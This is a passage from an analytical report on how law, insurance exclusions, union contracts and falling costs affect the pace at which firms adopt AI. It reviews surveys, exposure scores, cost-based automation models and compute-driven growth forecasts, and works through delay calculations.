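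The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. A European family in the Raines' position would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product. The company could still argue that the harm came from information in the conversation, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

The directive changes little for office automation. Only individuals can claim under it, and they cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone. A company whose AI bookkeeping software makes an expensive tax error would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The added cost therefore falls mainly on makers of consumer software and of machines that can injure people,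 including robots and vehicles.

The directive generally ends liability after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. American machine-tool builders sought a similar national limit for decades. The directive's limit may help software companies less, because they modify their products often and a substantial modification restarts the period.

### Insurers' exclusions and the new policies

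Until recently, most American business insurance policies did not mention AI, and lawyers generally assumed that the policies covered it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published six forms that exclude generative AI. By the end of July 2026 insurers had made 4,078 state filings for such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). The count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

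*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes an exclusion that removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from a general liability policy. This is the broadest form. Of two narrower forms, one excludes only advertising injury and the other excludes only injury and damage from products and finished work. Under the broadest form, a builder who used AI only for one cost estimate might find a later claim excluded if the estimate contributed to it. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed even broader wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

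A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer may never add it to a policy. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expected that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

Insurers' two main reasons to withdraw from AI coverage are that they cannot see how a customer uses AI and that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it pays about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If all the customers use the same model and suffer the loss together once in 1,000 years, the average is still $10 million a year, but a premium based on that average would not keep the insurer solvent when it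 had to pay $10 billion in a single year.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI. According to CSIS, CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. These specialist insurers will pay one customer at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Rosanes reports that contractors who lose cover under the ISO forms cannot replace it in the admitted market, which consists of state-licensed insurers using approved policies.

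### Whether firms held back for want of cover

CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. The argument is most convincing where customers demand proof of insurance. A builder that loses contracts because its policy excludes AI would have to stop using AI or find other cover, so the exclusion works like a rule against using AI.

For most other users the exclusion adds a cost, because they are allowed to use AI and pay any damages themselves. Suppose AI would save a firm $50,000 a year before the cost of the AI itself, and the firm needs a separate policy for $10,000 a year. The firm would then adopt AI when it costs $40,000 a year instead of $50,000. If the cost of AI halves every year, this delays adoption by about four months, and if it falls by 10% a year, by just over two years. A small firm might wait much longer if it could not afford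 a policy and a single claim would bankrupt it.

CSIS predicts slower adoption but gives no measured case of it. Its comparison with cyber insurance also suggests caution about the prediction. Insurers excluded many hacking losses from standard policies more than a decade ago, and the market for separate cyber cover took about 20 years to mature, yet companies kept moving their business online. But separate cyber policies were already on sale when the standard exclusions arrived, which is not generally true of AI.

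American adoption of AI rose while the exclusions spread. In surveys by the insurance broker Gallagher, the share of organizations using AI in at least part of their business rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Companies See AI Benefits, But ROI Timeline Stretches Into 2028* (2026). Rosanes cites a contractors' survey in which the share reporting a measurable effect from AI rose from 17% to 38% over the same period. Neither survey shows what would have happened with full cover. Gallagher also published its 2026 results in February, when few of the exclusions could have affected a renewal.

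Firms may also not have noticed the exclusions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI policies and many have lost AI cover anyway. Her company sells evidence that insurers can use to price AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem, but if she is right, the exclusions cannot yet have discouraged many firms. That could change as insurers refuse claims. In Gallagher's survey, one in five insurance professionals had a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance covered just over half of these, according to Insurance Journal.

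### What firms name as obstacles

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten workers that considered AI but do not use it for their reasons. In 2025, 70% said they lacked expertise, 54% cited unclear legal consequences, 53% feared violating data protection rules, and 18% thought AI was not useful to them, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by the AI Council, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI).

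These firms made up only 11.1% of all firms in the survey, so those that cited legal uncertainty were about 6% of the total. If all of them had adopted AI immediately, the share of firms using it would have risen from 20% to about 26%. In Germany, the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Destatis, the national statistics office. At that pace, an increase of six percentage points would take a little over half a year.

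The half-year estimate is probably too high for the firms in this group. Given how many firms cited each obstacle, at least 45% of those that cited legal uncertainty must also have cited missing expertise, so clearer law alone would not have persuaded all of them to adopt AI. But the calculation leaves out firms whose legal worries kept them from considering AI at all, and firms that use AI only for tasks they regard as safe.

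The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, a 2025 survey of 3,500 businesses, asked which obstacles they had faced and how significant each one was. The last column below multiplies the two results to estimate the share of all businesses that faced each obstacle and considered it significant.

| Obstacle | Named it | Of these, called it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
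| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Unclear regulation ranks about level with cost as a barrier to using AI, and well below the lack of a use or of skills. Businesses that see no use for AI have little reason to look into the rules, and concern is greater among those closer to using it. Of the 219 businesses that planned to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation. Among current users, 26% said it hindered wider use, and the figure for large businesses was 39%.

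The British questionnaire did not list insurance, union agreements or reliability as possible answers. Only 5% of businesses chose "other," but this does not show that such obstacles were rare, because people seldom volunteer a reason that a questionnaire leaves out. In follow-up interviews, some businesses wanted more confidence that AI was accurate, and an architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. Most firms have no union contract, so they could not name a union clause as an obstacle.

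The survey answers "unclear regulation" and "legal consequences" cover more than lawsuits. A European firm may be unsure what the EU's AI Act requires, especially since lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone some of its obligations. Neither survey separates that problem from not knowing who pays for an injury. Managers may also give a respectable reason for a decision they never examined closely, as some may have done when they blamed slow payback in the machine-tool survey of the 1980s.

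Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI also don't measure how much work it has handed over. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A studio that uses AI to schedule filming but is not allowed to replace its actors with it counts as an adopter, as does a bank that lets AI draft letters but not approve loans.

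## Forecasts of AI diffusion built on capability and cost

A capability-and-cost forecast assumes that firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Many published estimates of how AI will change work follow part or all of this rule. Few account for union contracts, lawsuits or licensing, and some give no dates.

### Scores for what AI could do

The most widely used estimates are exposure scores, which measure how much of each job AI could help with. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) started from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists 19,265 tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, sorted the work into three groups. E1 tasks were those a worker with ChatGPT could finish in at most half the time without any loss of quality. E2 tasks would need extra software built around the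 model to reach that speedup, and E0 tasks would not reach it either way.

An occupation's main score is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. A bookkeeper with ten tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, would score 40%. On this measure, 80% of American workers were in occupations scoring at least 10%, and 19% were in occupations scoring over 50%.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt large language models. They expected regulation, trust and "the distribution of power and interests" to make adoption differ between sectors, but their exposure scores include none of these. Typesetting at New York newspapers in the 1960s would have scored as highly exposed on a similar measure, but the score would not have shown that the printers' contract would keep the work manual until 1974.

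The scores also age quickly. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, object that policy studies still rely on the 2023 figures. They cite Yin and colleagues, who repeated the rating method with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across models. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who found that different exposure scores agree only weakly, and that a combination of five predicts unemployment better than any single one.

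Newer measures try to fix some of these problems. Dominski and Lee rate the latest models at several levels of capability and link the results to current employment surveys. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do or reorganize a meaningful part of it well and reliably enough at a workable cost, and it rates each task separately by country. Although it considers cost, the atlas describes what technology can do now and does not predict when firms will use it.

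### Whether automation would pay

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) might do. They asked people familiar with the work how accurate a replacement would have to be, then calculated the cost of a system that met that standard. In their model, a firm automates a task if the system costs less over five years than the workers' time.

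One example is a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system would save about $14,000 a year. Engineers would charge $1,765,000 to build it and $242,840 a year to maintain it. With the building cost spread over five years at 5% interest, the system would cost about $630,000 a year, or 45 times the saving.

Svanberg and colleagues concluded that firms across the economy would gain from automating vision tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for such work. With free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, the share rose to 49%. Scale made a larger difference, raising the share to 88% if a single system could do each task for every firm in the country.

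This method predicts the year in which a system's cost will fall below the cost of labor. That year depends heavily on how fast the system's cost falls. The bakery would buy the system after about five and a half years if the cost halved every year, after 17 years if it fell by 20% a year, and after 36 years if it fell by 10% a year.

Svanberg and colleagues discuss some reasons why AI may spread more slowly. Workers may resist it, and a seller of business software may win as few as one in five of the customers it approaches. They also simulate shared AI services that take years to find customers. But when they estimate how many jobs would disappear each year, they assume that every firm automates a task in the year it becomes profitable to do so.

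*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, lets the firm choose how accurate the system should be and have people do the remaining work. High accuracy is expensive because, in the 2024 paper's formula, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much training data. The cheapest choice is therefore often a system that does part of the task. Li and colleagues estimate that firms would gain from automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. This is lower than the earlier 23%, but the methods differ, so the drop does not show that automation became less attractive.

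Partial automation also weakens some blocking rules. A rule that requires a human beside the machine costs a firm nothing if it would keep a person to check the system's work anyway. The rule still raises costs if it requires more people than the firm would choose, as the port contract may for yard cranes.

### Growth models driven by computing power

Other forecasters predict capability itself from the computing power that companies devote to AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. He measured progress in "effective compute," which combines computing power with algorithm quality.

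In the report, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He then simulated how long the economy would take to supply it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the result was about three years, which implies that effective compute would grow more than 20-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, programmed the simulation and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can change the assumptions.

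Davidson's starting and end points are both dates when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Even if AI could automate all mental work in a given year, people would still do some of it if contracts or laws required that.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the path from AI investment to economic output. Spending on chips, data centers and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more kinds of task and supplies more "digital workers" for each kind. The extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner makes all investment decisions to maximize the long-run value of consumption, so the model has no firms that could sign a contract or lose a lawsuit.

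GATE includes some delays. Expanding factories and data centers quickly costs more than expanding them slowly, and an optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation will need. Users can assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or that they leave the workforce for good. None of the frictions Epoch AI describes is a rule that reserves a task for people, though Epoch AI suggests that others could extend the model to study labor market regulation.

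A rule that reserves some tasks for people could matter a great deal in a growth model. Suppose that every product takes 100 equally long steps, and the law reserves ten of them for people. If AI does the other 90 for free and all workers move to the remaining ten, output rises tenfold and then stops growing, however much computing power the economy adds. The limit is looser if customers will accept products that skip the reserved steps.

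### The delay formula at AI prices

The delay formula for cost-raising rules, ln(1 + k)/g, gives very short delays for AI because its cost is falling so fast. Here k is the fraction a rule adds to the cost, and g is the continuous annual rate at which the cost falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so g is ln(13), or 2.56. At that rate, a rule that adds 25% to the cost delays adoption by about a month, and a rule that made AI ten times as expensive would delay it by about 11 months.

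Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. The 25% rule would cause a delay of 19 days at the faster rate and 53 days at the slower one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, which imply delays of about ten weeks at the slowest rate and 12 days at the fastest. If the price of the model were the whole cost of using AI, insurance premiums and severance payments would hardly matter.

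A ban on an AI system delays adoption longer when the system's price is falling rapidly. Suppose an employer signs a four-year contract banning a system that currently costs twice what it would save. If the cost falls by 10% a year, the employer would not have bought the system for 6.6 years, so the ban causes no delay. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the employer would have bought it after about three months, so the ban delays the purchase by nearly three years and nine months.

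This makes some of the historical evidence a poor guide to bans on AI. California's ban on driverless trucks had little effect for most of the time it was in force because the technology was not ready. A ban on office software could start to delay adoption within months.

### Costs other than the model

The one-month figure has a serious weakness, because the model's price may be only a small part of what a firm spends to adopt AI. In the system that Svanberg and colleagues priced, a rented processor costs about 40 cents for each hour of work it replaces. A system that did the work of ten full-time inspectors would cost at most $8,000 a year in computing, compared with about $630,000 a year in engineering. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would reduce that total by about 1%. Svanberg and colleagues point out that the components that get cheaper fastest become a smaller share of the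 total, so how quickly the total falls depends increasingly on the components that get cheaper slowest.

Language models need less custom engineering than vision systems, because one model can handle text from many settings. But a firm still has to connect the model to its records, check the output and retrain its staff. Checking may remain necessary for some time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, including the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what AI costs in practice.

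Suppose that an AI system costs a firm $100,000 a year, $10,000 for the model and $90,000 for everything else, and saves $70,000 in wages. The model's price falls 13-fold a year and the other costs fall by 10% a year. After one year the model costs less than $800, but the total is still almost $82,000. The firm adopts the system after 2.4 years, when the total falls to $70,000. A rule that adds 25% to all costs postpones adoption to 4.5 years. This 2.1-year delay is almost exactly what the formula gives for a 10% yearly fall, because the model's price is negligible by then.

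The delay also depends on which cost the rule raises. If the rule adds 25% only to the price of the model, it causes almost no delay. If it adds a flat $25,000 a year that never falls, such as the pay of a part-time checker, the firm adopts after 6.6 years, a delay of 4.2 years.

The table shows how the delay depends on how fast the total cost falls.

| Yearly fall in total cost | Delay if a rule adds 25% | Delay if a rule doubles the cost |
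|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4.7-fold | 2 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 1 year |
| 20% | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 6.6 years |

It is unclear which row applies to most firms. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues expected language models to help write the software that makes them useful, which would make integration cheaper. If that is happening, the total cost could halve every year, and a rule that adds 25% to it would cause a delay of four months. The cost of checking will probably fall more slowly, because firms can cut it only as they learn where a model is reliable. A range of 10% to 50% seems reasonable for now for the annual fall in total cost, so the rule would cause a delay of four months to two years.

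### Whether firms can get around slow institutions

Forecasters disagree about whether slow organizational change will delay AI's effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the effects will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change." In one of their examples, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks, unless governments found faster ways to test drugs.

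In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years.

The opposing view, which Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism, is that sufficiently capable AI will overcome such obstacles. They attribute it to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics. A moderate version, which is easier to defend, holds that a company that reorganizes slowly will lose customers to a new one built around AI, and that AI itself can do much of the work of adapting. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical research will advance less than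 digital work by 2030, but adds that the potential gains will give people strong incentives and more resources to overcome the remaining obstacles.

The argument that institutions will slow AI diffusion assumes that reorganizing a business takes years, that better AI cannot shorten the process much, and that slow firms survive long enough to set the pace of diffusion. The historical cases support the first assumption. The *New York Times* took almost four years to finish automating its typesetting after winning the right to do so. General Motors' Hamtramck plant struggled for months, although no union rule stood in its way.

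But much of the delay in the historical cases came from machines that did not yet work, as with the robots at Hamtramck and driverless trucks in California. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Some of the delay that looks institutional may therefore come from limits of the technology, and that part would shrink as AI improves.

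The assumption that slow firms survive is weaker. Minnesota's iron mines cut their job classes after cheap Brazilian ore arrived, and the *Daily News* got its typesetting contract after showing it could publish without its printers. Waymo opened its own service, so it did not have to persuade any taxi company to reorganize.

The opposing case depends on a company outside the restriction being able to serve the same customers. That was possible in most of trucking, but not on the railways or at the East and Gulf Coast ports, where one agreement covered most of the industry, or in states that require a human driver. The restrictions that lasted longest covered nearly everyone in the market, and competition did little to end them.

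People had to install and program every earlier machine, so no historical case tests whether AI can do the work of adopting AI. This is the best reason to expect the future to differ from the past. AI could plausibly shorten a changeover like the four-year one at the *Times*, since much of that work would now be software. It can do less about delays that don't depend on the amount of work. A larger fleet can finish California's required test miles sooner, but it would not have shortened the 39 months the state took to write the rules.

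A large potential gain also gives companies a reason to lobby against a ban. California lifted its truck ban less than a year after driverless trucks began regular long-distance service in Texas. In Massachusetts and New York, however, unions responded to working robotaxis by defending the existing driver requirements. Rapid progress in AI could therefore lead to more blocking rules as well as more pressure to remove them.

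On this evidence, competition will probably weaken rules that bind a single employer, and falling prices will weaken rules that only add to the cost of AI. Laws and industry-wide contracts are more likely to survive. Kapoor and colleagues are right that such obstacles can outlast a technical advance, but the historical cases do not show that institutions alone generally delay adoption by decades.

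### Adding the missing terms

A forecaster can correct a capability-and-cost forecast one sector at a time, mainly by finding work where a rule could block automation. In the United States this includes cargo handling at the East and Gulf Coast ports, some film and television work, city transit, and driving in states that require a person at the wheel. It also includes law and medicine, because licensing laws reserve some decisions for people. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI.

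A forecaster needs to know how much of the sector's work each rule covers, when it expires, who can change it, and whether customers can buy the same service from a provider it does not bind. If a contract covers 30% of a sector's workers but their employers compete with non-union firms, the share of work it protects will shrink as customers switch to those firms.

The historical cases give a rough idea of how long a block can last once a machine is ready.

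| What the rule blocked | Estimated delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Running freight diesels without firemen | 8 to 14 years | Arbitration imposed by Congress |
| Automated typesetting in New York | At most 11 years | Lifetime job guarantees |
| Driverless cars in Britain | At most 3 years | Approval system expected in 2027 |
| Driverless trucks in California | At most about 2 years | New state rules |
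| Full automation at East and Gulf ports | Unknown; banned since 2018 | In force until at least 2030 |

These figures support a delay of one to 14 years for work that a rule blocks across a whole market. The typical delay is probably nearer the short end, because long disputes leave more of a record than contracts that allowed a machine after brief talks. Where a rule adds 25% to the cost but does not block the work, the implied delay is one month to two years.

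Forecasts should report work that rules delay separately from work that they don't. If a rule blocks 10% of a sector's work for eight years and nothing delays the rest, the average delay is about ten months, but no job is delayed by that amount. A forecast based on the average would predict automation too early for a port where the rule applies and too late for an office where it doesn't.

A block also delays the later dates in a forecast far more than the early ones. Suppose a forecast has AI spreading through a sector along a logistic curve, from 10% of the work in 2028 to 50% in 2033 and 90% in 2038, and a rule bans AI from part of the work until 2040. The rest of the work follows the original curve.

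| Share of work the rule covers | When AI reaches 50% of all work | When AI reaches 80% of all work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | 2036 |
| 10% | Six months later | A year and a half later |
| 40% | More than three and a half years later | Not before 2040 |
| 60% | Not before 2040 | Not before 2040 |

Rules that block automation cover a small share of jobs, so a forecast of when AI will take over half of the work in an economy may need little correction for them, but a forecast of when it will take over all of the work needs a large correction. Davidson's end point, AI that could do 100% of mental work, is useful for studying capability but would be a poor guide to when employers will stop needing people for that work.

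The technology is at least as uncertain as the rules. The most optimistic robot forecasts of the early 1980s were nearly four times too high, an error equal to about six years of growth at the rate robots actually achieved. The 3.6-fold difference between exposure ratings suggests that estimates of what AI can do are no more precise than those forecasts were. A forecaster who allowed for uncertainty about contracts and licenses but treated the capability date as certain would still be overconfident.

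Forecasts can also change suddenly when labor contracts expire. The East and Gulf Coast port contract, the writers' contract and the actors' contract all end in 2030. The ban on full automation at the ports has already survived one renewal, so a forecaster should estimate the chance that these restrictions will end in 2030 rather than assume that they will.
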